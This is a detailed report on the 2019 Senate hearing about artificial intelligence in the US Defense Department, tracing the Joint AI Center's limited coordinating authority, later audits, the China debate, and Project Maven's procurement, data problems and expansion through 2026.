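# The March 2019 Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence in the US Department of Defense

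## The hearing, its witnesses and the case for urgency

On 12 March 2019 three Pentagon officials testified to the US Senate about how the Department of Defense was researching, buying and using artificial intelligence (AI). They appeared before the Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities, a nine-member panel of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The department had hundreds of AI projects spread across many offices, and it had recently opened the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to put AI into use and better coordinate the other projects. The senators wanted to know whether this arrangement was working, what kept the military from buying commercial AI, how the department would handle the ethical problems, and whether the United States was staying ahead of China.

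The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021) is the official record of the hearing and the fullest source on it. It contains the transcript, the witnesses' prepared statements and their answers to senators' written follow-up questions.

The hearing was the subcommittee's first of the 116th Congress, which had convened that January. It ran from 2:37 to 3:53 p.m., during a series of floor votes, so Joni Ernst of Iowa, the Republican chair, and Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat, took turns presiding. Two other Democrats attended, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, but none of the other four Republicans did. Ernst planned to spend the next few months on technologies in which she thought the country risked falling behind, including hypersonic weapons and quantum computing, and she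 began with AI.

### The witnesses and their organizations

Peter Highnam was deputy director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term, high-risk research. He wrote that DARPA had more than 24 programs to advance AI itself and more than 55 others that used it. In September 2018 the agency announced AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion over several years. Its aims were to make existing machine learning more robust, apply it to military systems, and explore what DARPA calls the "third wave" of AI, systems that can reason in context.

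Michael Brown, who had led the technology companies Symantec and Quantum, took over the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) about six months before the hearing. DIU looks for products that already work commercially and tests them as military prototypes. Brown said it aimed to have a company under contract within 60 days and a prototype in the field within 24 months, or 12 to 18 months for software.

Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan of the Air Force had directed the JAIC for just over two months. He came to the center from Project Maven, which applied machine learning to drone video and other intelligence. The JAIC's job was to spread AI that was ready for use across the services. Shanahan described the division of labor as "from AI now to AI next, and Mr. Brown in between."

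Aircraft maintenance shows how the officials meant this to work. DIU had found a company that predicted part failures for commercial airlines and gave it a six-month trial on the E-3 Sentry, a radar surveillance plane. The team first compared the software's predictions with past failures. From early results, DIU projected that the software could cut unscheduled maintenance by 28 percent across six of the plane's subsystems, though no fleet had yet achieved this. DIU was working with the JAIC to extend the software to other aircraft and to ground vehicles. DARPA's work with the JAIC was less advanced. Highnam was glad to have a partner to take on engineering, deployment and upkeep, but Shanahan said the two organizations were still in early talks and had not identified any programs to hand over.

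Lisa Porter, the deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, did not testify at the Senate hearing, though she is sometimes named as a fourth witness. She had appeared three months earlier, on 11 December 2018, before the House subcommittee of the same name, alongside the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy. The House Armed Services Committee published the transcript as *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019). Brown's written statement to the Senate cites her House testimony on the need to test AI against measures tied to specific missions, which may explain the confusion. The two hearings are also easy to mix up because Deasy told the House that the JAIC was "up and running and open for business," and Shanahan closed his Senate statement with almost the same words.

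The Pentagon's own coverage contains a different mistake. Terri Moon Cronk, in *DOD’s Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Outlined Before Senate*, listed DARPA's director, Steven Walker, as a witness and quoted him as saying that it was a great time to be at DARPA, but Highnam said this. The press release from Ernst's office, *Chairman Ernst Holds ETC Subcommittee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, names the three witnesses correctly but credits her with questions about attracting recruits and using military reservists. Neither question appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee record.

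### The months before the hearing

Almost everything the witnesses described was new. In June 2018 Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense and a different person from General Shanahan, ordered the department to create the JAIC. FedScoop (2019) reported that he approved a classified AI strategy the same month. Members of Congress were uneasy about the department's AI work. James Langevin, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee, recalled at the December hearing that he had seen "a disjointed, ad hoc approach" in its AI policies and programs.

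In August 2018, Congress used the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 to order the department to coordinate its AI work and plan how to move the technology into operational use (section 238). Congress also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent 15-member body, to advise on American competitiveness in the field (section 1051).

Several government initiatives on AI followed in the month before the hearing. On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The next day the Department of Defense published an unclassified summary of its AI strategy. On 11 March, the day before the Senate hearing, the commission met for the first time. Its press release, which the privacy group EPIC later submitted in a lawsuit and included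 in its *Index of Exhibits* (2020), names Eric Schmidt, then an adviser to Google's parent company Alphabet, as chairman and Heinrich as one of three members of Congress who took part. Shanahan also spoke to the commissioners. Heinrich told the hearing that he and several colleagues were launching a Senate caucus on AI that week.

Because of this timing, the witnesses had few results to report, though they could describe their plans in detail. On several of the larger questions, they pointed to work that the commission or the White House had not yet done.

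### Who asked what

After the hearing, senators sent 28 written questions, which Congress calls questions for the record. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, who missed the hearing, sent five of them. Brown's answers mention a DIU solicitation from April 2019, so he finished at least some of them weeks after the hearing.

| Senator | Topics raised in the room | Written questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ernst | How the organizations coordinate research; AI for office work and the department's audit | 5, on office work and slow acquisition |
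| Peters | Barriers to using commercial technology; ethics | 6, on Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, federal research, the workforce and data |
| Shaheen | China, stolen intellectual property and immigration; small business | None |
| Heinrich | Whether the JAIC has the authority it needs; how to measure its results; cultural change | 12, on startups, cloud computing, ethics, JAIC projects, recruitment and spending |
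| Hirono | Absent | 5, on ethics and predictive maintenance |

Twenty of the 28 written questions were for Shanahan, 15 of them for him alone. The senators evidently thought the success of the department's plans depended on the new center.

### The exchange on China

Much of the hearing's case for urgency concerned China. Ernst opened with the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and with Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in the field "will rule the world." (She dated the Chinese plan to "last year," but Brown's written statement dates it to July 2017.) Brown added that China wanted a domestic AI market of about $60 billion by 2025 and that Chinese local governments had pledged more than $7 billion in funding. He placed Russia behind China and the United States. Yet Shaheen was the only senator who named China in a question to the witnesses, and none of the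 28 written questions mentions it.

She asked what the American strategy was for making sure that the United States, rather than China, became the leader. Brown answered first and said that the issue went well beyond the Department of Defense. He took the Cold War as his model, arguing that the country had won a technology race with the Soviet Union by investing in itself. Federally funded research had produced the internet, GPS and miniaturized electronics, and after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the country had put new effort into teaching science and engineering. He said it needed to do that again and needed a sense of national purpose. He wondered how many Americans had heard of the president's executive order. He warned that the race would last for generations, well past "one administration, or two."

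Shaheen asked whether the country was doing these things, and Brown said it could always do more. She asked what more, and pressed him again when he began to answer in general terms. He said China probably had more patents and more money going into startups, while the United States had its education system, its lead in specialized AI chips and the long-term research that DARPA paid for. He thought the United States was still ahead in that kind of pioneering work but had to make better use of its strengths. He did not name a program to expand, a sum to spend or a law to change. Peters later asked in writing what more the federal government should do for research, and Brown called for a "generational investment in science and technology," again without giving a figure.

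Porter had given the House a similar assessment in December. She said the United States was ahead but in danger of losing its position, and her first piece of evidence was academic talent in America, Britain and Canada. None of these officials offered a single measure of who was ahead, and the measures they mentioned can give conflicting results. A country can lead in patents and startup funding but trail in chips and universities, so "ahead" depended a good deal on what the speaker counted.

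Shaheen then asked how worried the witnesses were that China was stealing American intellectual property, including AI, and that the United States had not worked out an adequate response. Shanahan first returned to her earlier question. He said he could ask the services for their best AI people, but there were too few, and training more would take decades. He added that the executive order was a start but still needed an implementation plan. On theft, he said the government took the problem far more seriously than it had five years before, citing its campaign to persuade people not to use equipment from China's Huawei. He said his staff, at Project Maven and now at the JAIC, worked to stop outsiders from learning what data they held or how they had built their algorithms. He did not give details or estimate how much China had already taken.

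Shaheen ended by saying that immigration should be part of the strategy. American universities had depended on talented people from around the world for 30 or 40 years, she said, and it was not in the country's interest to discourage them from coming or to send them home as soon as they finished. She did not put this as a question, and no witness responded. Her point deserved an answer, because Shanahan had just described a shortage of AI specialists and Brown had just listed education among the country's main advantages. Brown had also said in his opening statement that China drew on American talent by recruiting in the United States and forming partnerships with American universities, but no one at the hearing weighed that risk against the benefits of openness.

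China came up again when Shaheen asked how to encourage small businesses to do more AI research. Shanahan said he did not want the best American companies to take venture capital from China, and that some would if the government gave them no other opportunity.

### Brown's claim about Chinese law

In his spoken statement, Brown said that under China's policy of "civil-military fusion," the law required the immediate transfer of every commercial AI innovation to the Chinese military. If true, this would change the whole comparison with China. His written statement discusses Chinese AI policy at length, with footnotes, but does not include the claim. Brown already knew the subject, having co-written a 2018 DIU study on how China acquires American technology.

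Military-civil fusion, as scholars usually translate it, is the Chinese government's long-running effort to get its civilian and defense industries to share talent, resources and inventions. In *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found no statute that compels companies to take part. A law on fusion had been drafted by the fall of 2018 but then made little progress. Other laws impose duties that sound sweeping, such as the National Security Law of 2015, which obliges citizens and companies to safeguard national security. Officials could perhaps interpret such a clause broadly enough to demand technology, but CNAS judged that none of these laws sets up a system of compulsory transfer.

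Even without a statute, Chinese officials can force a company to hand over a particular technology if the military wants it, according to CNAS. This partly supports Brown, but it falls far short of giving the military every innovation immediately. Companies also stall. When regulators asked the ride-hailing firm Didi for user data, it was slow to comply and then delivered the data as paper printouts. Chinese experts estimated that, as of 2019, only about 2 percent of the country's private high-tech companies did defense work, mostly in supporting roles.

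That share may well have grown. At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. As a group, these companies won more contracts than either state-owned firms or research institutions, though the old defense establishment still accounted for 11 of the 15 most successful suppliers. The data cover only public notices and companies reported their own ownership, so McFaul and colleagues cannot rule out hidden state ties or secret transfers. They did find a market in which some 3,800 organizations bid for this work, which suggests that the military does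 not already receive every invention by right.

The evidence supports a weaker version of Brown's claim: China's military wants commercial AI and increasingly buys it. The difference had practical consequences because senior officials kept repeating the stronger version. Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo both told audiences that the law required Chinese companies to share their technology with the military. In May 2020 President Trump ordered visa restrictions on Chinese students and researchers from universities with links to military-civil fusion. His order defined military-civil fusion in a way that CNAS considered largely detached from the actual policy.

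The weaker version also makes China's position look more like America's. Brown told the senators that "misaligned economics", rather than culture or ethics, usually kept Silicon Valley and the Pentagon apart. CNAS describes much the same problem in China, where technology companies could often make more money from civilian customers and found military licensing a burden. China responded in part by setting up a small team in Shenzhen, the country's technology hub, to find commercial products for military use. The team's closest American counterpart, as far as CNAS could tell, was DIU.

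## The Joint AI Center's start-up and its power to coordinate

The JAIC had to build AI tools for the military, which required money and staff, while also coordinating the AI work of other offices, which required some authority over those offices. In March 2019 Shanahan told the senators that he had the authority he needed. Nine months later, researchers he had hired to assess the department's AI work concluded that he lacked that authority.

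### Projects, data and tools

In his prepared statement for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Shanahan (2019) described two kinds of project. "National mission initiatives" dealt with problems that several services shared. The JAIC would usually run these itself, with teams made up of its own staff and specialists on loan. "Component mission initiatives" dealt with the problems of a single service or agency, which would run the project while the JAIC helped with money, software, advice and contacts in industry.

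The JAIC had two national initiatives under way. One used AI to predict when H-60 helicopters would need maintenance, starting with those of the Army and its special operations forces. Shanahan thought there was enough data to train an algorithm and that the JAIC could set clear criteria for judging the return on its investment. The project also supported the secretary of defense's instruction to the services to keep more of their equipment ready for use. The other adapted software from Project Maven to help the military support civilian agencies during wildfires and hurricanes. Shanahan liked it because it could save lives and would bring in state governments, charities, companies and universities.

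The JAIC had also started working with US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency to design a cyber initiative planned for fiscal 2020. Its software would map the military's networks, detect suspicious events and identify accounts that intruders had taken over. The JAIC was still defining the problem for a further initiative, on operations against rival powers. For the smaller component projects, Shanahan was talking to the services about uses such as suicide prevention, personnel management and war planning.

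The JAIC also planned for each project to add to a "common foundation" that later projects could use, a shared store of data, software tools and standards, with cloud computing to run them on. Shanahan called this foundation essential to spreading AI across the department. It and money were his two inducements for other offices to work with him. He told Heinrich that he could offer them "one-stop shopping", but conceded that the idea did not always work as well as it sounded.

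Shanahan told Ernst that automating routine office tasks might bring some of the biggest and quickest savings, but that the JAIC had not been focusing on it a couple of months earlier. He was now working out how to set up a small office to help others do it, probably starting with finance. When Ernst asked whether AI could help the department finally get a clean audit, Shanahan said it could, if someone could work out the scope of the task. Highnam was more cautious in his written answer. He wrote that AI could help auditors, for example by flagging fraudulent transactions, but that applying the accounting rules took knowledge "well beyond current AI capabilities."

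### Staff and money

The JAIC had 30 people in March 2019, and Shanahan expected more than 50 within five months. It would not receive permanent posts until fiscal 2020, which began that October. Deasy had told the House in December 2018 that the center had about 30 people, so it had hardly grown in three months. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), which Shanahan had commissioned from the research organization RAND, reported that the early staff were mostly military officers on six-month assignments. The center therefore had to keep replacing people while it tried to expand. By the end of 2019 it had 75 posts for the new fiscal year, along with a chief science officer, a chief technology officer and a chief of acquisitions.

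Heinrich asked in writing how the department would divide the $927 million it had requested for AI in fiscal 2020. Shanahan's answer, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee record, covered three organizations:

| Organization | Fiscal 2020 request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $409 million | 44% |
| JAIC | $268 million | 29% |
| Project Maven | $250 million | 27% |

The $927 million was only part of what the department planned to spend on AI. The acting secretary of defense had classified the full total as secret, so the public cannot tell what share of it these three organizations accounted for. Even with access to the classified figures, the spending would be hard to track because, as Heinrich noted, AI had no budget line of its own and much of the money was inside larger programs.

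Shanahan planned to spend about $30 million of the JAIC's share on six to ten component initiatives, or $3 million to $5 million each. That was 11 percent of the center's request, which seems modest for money meant to persuade the services to cooperate, but he expected it to meet all the demand that year. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the center's fiscal 2020 budget was $242.5 million, somewhat less than the request but well above the previous year's $89 million.

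### Coordination without control

Ernst first asked how the organizations coordinated their research. Shanahan replied that in fiscal 2018 the department had 511 projects with AI as their primary focus, though he warned that the number varied with who compiled it. He did not know whether all 511 served the national defense strategy. He wanted to start by finding out what projects would exist in fiscal 2020, what they were for and how much they cost. He added that he did not mean to threaten anyone's budget. This reassurance was useful because an office that feared losing money would have a reason to describe less of its work as AI.

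The memo in which Patrick Shanahan created the center, quoted by Tarraf and colleagues, set the rules for coordination. Other offices had to coordinate with the JAIC on any AI initiative that cost more than $15 million a year. For cheaper ones, collaboration was only "highly encouraged." The JAIC's director was to keep an account of the department's AI initiatives, and officials would review the threshold every year.

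Shanahan wrote in his prepared statement that the JAIC would try to get the services' larger projects to use common tools, test their systems rigorously and share what they learned. It would not direct how the services carried out their projects or hold the money for them. He expected the center to take on a greater role over time, "when properly resourced."

Heinrich asked whether this coordination was actually happening. "It's not fully in place yet," Shanahan said, adding that he intended to set up the necessary structure. In his prepared statement, he had said only that the JAIC "will" coordinate this work. In his later written answer, he said that current procedures required the services to coordinate on projects above $15 million. But he still lacked a full picture, and the department could not yet tell whether offices were following the rule. For fiscal 2020 he was relying on requests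 for information from the department's comptroller and its cost analysts, and the chief information officer would not begin to record AI spending in the information technology budget until fiscal 2021.

Shanahan told Ernst that a $200,000 research project at the University of Michigan might be exactly what the department needed for a long-term insight into autonomous vehicles. The question, he said, was whether anyone knew about it "at a central level." A project of that size was one seventy-fifth of the $15 million threshold, so the office paying for it had no duty to tell Shanahan about it, even though he had a duty to keep track of AI initiatives. He never said how many of the 511 projects were above the threshold.

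Senator Peters asked Shanahan whether the JAIC had enough authority to buy commercial technology. Shanahan said it had the authorities it needed for now, but he reserved the right to return in a year and "make a different case." Senator Heinrich asked whether he had enough authority to coordinate other offices' projects. Shanahan said that section 238 "will grant those authorities" and then that he believed he already had them. But the department had not yet formally chosen the official whom section 238 required it to put in charge of coordination. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* reported that the deputy secretary, David Norquist, gave that role to the JAIC's director in October 2019, seven months after the hearing. Even then, the director could offer the services guidance but could not give them orders.

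Heinrich also asked how Congress should measure the center's results, and by when. Shanahan proposed to judge it by whether it delivered its projects and whether they produced a return on investment. He allowed a year "in some respects" for delivering capabilities, and two years before starting to ask whether the department was changing. He warned that early algorithms would not transform anything, because they were meant to let users find faults so that developers could improve the next version. These expectations were sensible, but he set no numerical target for the JAIC, so it would have been hard for Congress to say in 2020 or 2021 that the center had failed.

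### RAND's assessment

Shanahan mentioned the RAND study in his prepared statement, and it is the best early test of what he told the senators. Tarraf and colleagues held 68 interviews with government officials, 59 of them in the Department of Defense, and 34 with people in industry and academia. The government interviews began three weeks after the hearing and ran from April to August 2019. The researchers also wrote six historical case studies and reviewed the department's AI investments in an annex that RAND did not release.

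Tarraf and colleagues' central finding was that the department had given the JAIC a sweeping mission without the means to carry it out. The center could not direct investments or stop a project that conflicted with the department's strategy. It could catalogue AI projects, but they did not see how a catalogue would help spread AI across the department. They were also unsure that the catalogue would be reliable, because it was unclear who decided what counted as an AI project or whether different offices decided in the same way.

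Tarraf and colleagues found that many officials and company executives did not understand what the JAIC was for or how it related to the services. Some wanted it to be a library of good practice, others a center of expertise for particular tasks, and others a more powerful agency that answered directly to the secretary or his deputy. The researchers did not think better publicity would solve this, because the department had not settled what it wanted the center to be.

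The study also criticized the department's AI strategy, and those published by the Army and the Air Force, for lacking baselines and metrics to judge progress. The two services also had different priorities, with the Army concentrating on AI for combat operations and the Air Force on data and infrastructure. Tarraf and colleagues wanted the JAIC to replace its vague mission to spread AI with a precise five-year goal and yearly targets.

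Breaking Defense cautioned that Shanahan had hired RAND, which recommended giving his center more power. But the finding on authority does not depend on trusting the researchers or the people they interviewed, because Shanahan himself had told the Senate that the JAIC would not control other offices' projects or money. RAND also found that his organization lacked a clear purpose, which a sponsor looking for praise would not have wanted to read.

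Shanahan and RAND disagreed mostly over what the JAIC was supposed to achieve. If its job was to learn what other offices were doing and offer help, the authority he described in March could have been enough, as long as those offices cooperated. Tarraf and colleagues assumed it had the more ambitious job of transforming the whole department, and several companies had told them that such a change needed strong central direction and years of guaranteed funding.

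RAND offered two remedies. The bolder one was to give the JAIC legal powers over the services' AI budgets and personnel. Breaking Defense noted that this would require a law from Congress, which would be reversing its recent policy of returning control of weapons programs to the services. The milder one was to strengthen each service's AI organization and form a council of those organizations' leaders, which the JAIC's director would chair but not control.

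RAND also expected AI to take longer to spread than Shanahan's timetable might suggest. *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), a later summary of the study, estimated that business applications would take up to five years to reach wide use. Tools that support missions, such as Maven, would mostly take five to ten years, and AI in weapons mostly more than ten. These estimates were for full-scale use, so they do not contradict Shanahan's hope of delivering something within a year, but they suggest that two years was too short to see the department change. They also suggest that office automation, which the JAIC had only just begun to consider, would spread soonest.

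In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, Congress adopted neither remedy in full, but it had the JAIC's director report directly to the deputy secretary for two years and let the center award up to $75 million in new contracts through fiscal 2025. These changes gave the JAIC better access to the department's leaders and more freedom to buy, but no control over what the military services spent. According to GAO, the center gradually stopped building its own AI systems and turned to providing other offices with technical services, advice and help with contracts.

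### The search for a complete list

Shanahan had told Ernst that the department owed Congress and the public an account of its AI projects. Over the next several years, auditors found that it was far from having one. In June 2020 the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* examined the department's progress on common rules for AI and its protection of AI data against cyber threats. C4ISRNET's *Watchdog finds the Pentagon needs to improve artificial intelligence project management* (2020) reported that the JAIC had missed a March 2020 deadline for issuing a governance framework. The inspector general recommended that the JAIC adopt a standard definition of AI, share data better and develop a way to keep an accurate count of projects. Officials told GAO in July 2021 that they had closed or resolved these recommendations.

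In December 2020, congressional appropriators still complained of a lack of coordination among the department's "myriad" AI programs and ordered the JAIC to list them all. The center delivered a first inventory in April 2021, two years after the hearing, listing 685 projects and budget accounts that included AI.

The JAIC had changed its method and used a broader set of definitions, so the new count should not be read as growth from Shanahan's 511. GAO found that the new list was also incomplete because it left out all classified projects and everything paid for with operations and maintenance funds, including the JAIC's own operating budget. The JAIC could not estimate how many activities were missing or add up the department's AI spending. GAO surveyed 39 organizations in the department and found that they had no consistent way of defining AI or tracking their work on it.

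In his written answer, Shanahan had said he expected the information technology budget to start capturing AI spending in fiscal 2021. But only 135 of the 685 activities in the inventory, about one in five, had appeared in that year's technology budget, partly because the department's budget rules exempted many programs embedded in weapon systems.

GAO also examined nine AI strategies and plans. Only one fully set out activities, milestones and performance measures, and none fully described the resources required. Tarraf and colleagues had found similar weaknesses in 2019. The department agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations.

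### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

When GAO published its report in March 2022, the department was already replacing the JAIC. It had announced in December 2021 that a new Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) would take the center's place, and the new office began work in February 2022. The CDAO also took charge of the chief data officer and the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists. The department intended to close the JAIC formally by the end of September 2022.

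The CDAO inherited the coordination problem. In its later updates, GAO closed six of its seven recommendations, crediting the department with a new AI strategy, a common vocabulary and a plan for tracking its investments. Some of these closures reflected less progress than GAO had asked for. It had requested performance indicators but accepted a process for developing them. It had also requested a plan to build up the common foundation, but the department merged parts of the foundation into its main data platform and then stopped supporting the foundation altogether. GAO accepted the tools that replaced it.

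GAO left open the recommendation closest to Heinrich's question, which was that the department define who was responsible for what when its organizations worked together on AI. The CDAO issued its own charter in November 2024, but by August 2025 it had not published the directive that would assign responsibilities to everyone else. That same month, the department reorganized the office and ordered a revision of the charter. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), by the DoD Office of Inspector General, found that the CDAO was overdue in producing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the new strategy.

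Staffing has remained a problem in at least one part of the system. In February 2026, the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions, according to a GAO finding reported that October in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

On 13 November 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) attributes the change to President Trump's direction that the government say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Existing programs and contracts were to continue under the new name. The office supports the Maven Smart System, which shares part of its name with the project Shanahan ran before the JAIC. On 24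 November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were urging the Pentagon to tell the public more about the office, as it had done when the office was the CDAO.

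## Project Maven's lessons on buying, data and talent

Shanahan directed Project Maven for two years before he took over the JAIC, and much of his advice to the senators came from that experience. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 because its drones and satellites were collecting far more imagery than its analysts could look at. Maven's algorithms searched the images and labeled objects so analysts could concentrate on the parts that mattered. By 2019 the project was expanding from drone video to high-altitude photographs and captured enemy material.

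In the Senate Armed Services Committee record, Shanahan called Maven the department's "pathfinder" for AI. The JAIC inherited its first tools from the project, along with templates for contracts and tests and the practice of using complaints about an early algorithm to shape the next version. Maven had tried commercial products before building its own. Shanahan believed AI would remain "science fiction" to people until they had used it. He thought the military needed to experiment with it as armies had experimented with new weapons between the world wars. But he admitted not everyone in the department accepted the change, even after two years of Maven.

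### What became of Maven

After Google left the project in 2018, the data analytics company Palantir became its main industry partner. The project's best-known product is now Palantir's Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how the system combines drone video, satellite images, troop positions and other data on one map. Algorithms draw a yellow box around a possible target. The user can then compare the aircraft or weapons available to attack it, by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen.

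Responsibility for Maven has moved several times. In 2022 the department split most of it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced the image-recognition models, and the CDAO, the JAIC's successor, which paid for the Maven Smart System's licenses. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the CDAO, since renamed the Super Intelligence Office, to take over running the system. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), he also wanted the system to become a "program of record" by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defense budget.

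The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a senior official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Much of the growth came after the United States went to war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said at the same event that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Every regional command was using Maven by March (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). In October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorized personnel at all levels (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Poland has also bought the software (Adamowski, 30 November 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

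Maven seems to have made targeting much less labor-intensive. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which an Army corps used the system with a targeting cell of about 20 people and matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had drawn on more than 2,000. This comparison and Stanley's count of targets measure efficiency, but neither shows how often the software or its users picked the wrong target.

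Maven's spread supports Shanahan's argument for giving users imperfect tools early. It also fits RAND's estimate of five to ten years for tools of this kind.

### Three ways to buy

Peters asked the witnesses what kept the military from adopting commercial AI, and suggested slow procurement, late budgets and security reviews as possible causes. All three witnesses had found ways to speed up procurement, though for different kinds of purchases.

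Shanahan said people were surprised that Maven had bought commercial technology under the department's standard contracting regulations, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). He credited a Marine colonel who was both an intelligence professional and a certified acquisition expert, probably Drew Cukor, whom CSIS describes as Maven's founding director. Shanahan wanted other contracting methods available too, but at the JAIC he had not yet needed the special authorities that Congress had granted.

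His written answers were less favorable to the acquisition process. He told Ernst that it was "still oriented primarily towards materiel weapon systems rather than software development." Software developers need to keep changing a product in response to users, even after it enters service. He thought the DFARS was often flexible enough for this, but only when used by people who knew it very well, and he said simpler rules would help. So Maven had shown that an expert could buy AI quickly under the existing rules, but not that an ordinary contracting office could. The JAIC was still looking for such experts, and it relied mainly on existing contracts in its first year.

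DIU published a problem description of a sentence or a paragraph, instead of detailed requirements, and invited any company to propose a solution. It used "other transaction" agreements, a flexible alternative to standard government contracts, and tried to offer intellectual property terms that commercial companies would recognize. It restated classified problems as unclassified ones where it could. In his prepared statement, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives within the Defense Innovation Unit*, Brown (2019) counted 103 companies that had won contracts since June 2016, 43 of them new to defense work.

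DIU had depended on an Army contracting office in New Jersey that could not keep up with demand, and it gained the authority to make its own agreements only in November 2018. Brown warned that security clearances kept some of the best companies from working on the department's most important problems.

Highnam said DARPA, which was buying research, normally took six to nine months to get a successful applicant under contract. For its AI Exploration program, DARPA gave applicants 30 days to respond to a topic and aimed to make awards within another 60. It had made 48 awards worth $45 million, an average of just under $1 million each, for feasibility studies lasting up to 18 months. Highnam told Ernst that DARPA had met no roadblocks, which he attributed to the freedom Congress and the department gave it.

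These awards suited universities and small companies. Small businesses had received about 14 percent of DARPA's AI research money in fiscal 2018. Shaheen asked whether Congress should reserve more money for the Small Business Innovation Research program, but no witness said yes or no.

DIU's and DARPA's deadlines covered only the start of a project. A company could win a contract in 60 days, build a successful prototype and still wait for a military service to find the money to buy it. Brown acknowledged this problem when Peters raised the budget process. He hoped the JAIC would help by setting up production contracts that all the services could use, but no one at the hearing suggested a way to deal with late budgets.

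Maven's later history suggests that avoiding the usual process has drawbacks as well as benefits. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that Maven had grown so fast because it had "very little structure." She doubted it would have done so had it become a program of record earlier. But she said that because Maven lacked that status, the services had not organized formal training or provided enough computing power.

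Buying commercial products can also leave the department dependent on a supplier. Palantir's first five-year contract for the system, signed in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million, and a year later the department raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that if Maven became the military's main command-and-control platform, it would lock the company in for a decade.

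The department has already had this problem with one part of the system. Maven's language-model features ran on Anthropic's Claude, the first advanced commercial model available on classified networks. In 2026 the department and Anthropic disagreed over limits on how the military could use Claude, and the department ordered its vendors to remove the model from their defense products. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that he could not easily switch to another model because connecting one to classified systems took so much work. He promised never to rely on a single model again. CSIS reported that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had since agreed to supply models for classified networks, but that it was unclear which would run in Maven.

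### Helicopter records and predicted repairs

The most detailed account of the department's data problems came in response to Hirono's written questions about predictive maintenance, the use of data to estimate when a part will fail. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) explains the idea with a vehicle tire. A crew can wait for the tire to burst or replace it on a fixed schedule, such as every 30,000 miles. Predictive maintenance instead combines sensor readings with past records to work out when that particular tire needs replacing.

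Shanahan's answers to Hirono were more guarded than his earlier assurance that there was enough H-60 data to train an algorithm. He wrote that the department's maintenance records were often not good enough for AI. Important details were missing, wrong or too coarse, and the services kept inconsistent records on related equipment. The algorithm learns from past failures, so if a record names the wrong part, it learns to connect the warning signs with the wrong fault.

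For the time being, the JAIC had specialists correct the records and fill in gaps. Shanahan wanted mechanics to enter better data in the first place, the services to use common terms, and future equipment contracts to give the government ownership of the data it needed. He told Ernst that a single helicopter was a "seemingly simple" case, but that its lessons would apply to every other aircraft.

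Hirono also asked whether the software would work on ships, which have limited computing power and bandwidth. Shanahan did not answer directly, but wrote that the Navy had already blamed poor connections for some of the missing H-60 data. A ship that cannot send its records ashore adds nothing to the training data, and it may also struggle to receive an improved algorithm.

Brown gave more encouraging figures. DIU projected a 28 percent reduction in unscheduled maintenance for the E-3, and early results suggested a cut of more than 32 percent across ten subsystems of the C-5, a large transport plane.

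Checking predictions against past failures, as DIU had done, is a sensible start. It can show whether the software would have predicted those failures, how many false alarms it would have raised, and which parts it handles best. It doesn't test whether mechanics will trust a warning enough to remove a part that still works, or whether a replacement will be in stock. The percentages also cover only the subsystems that DIU examined, not the whole aircraft.

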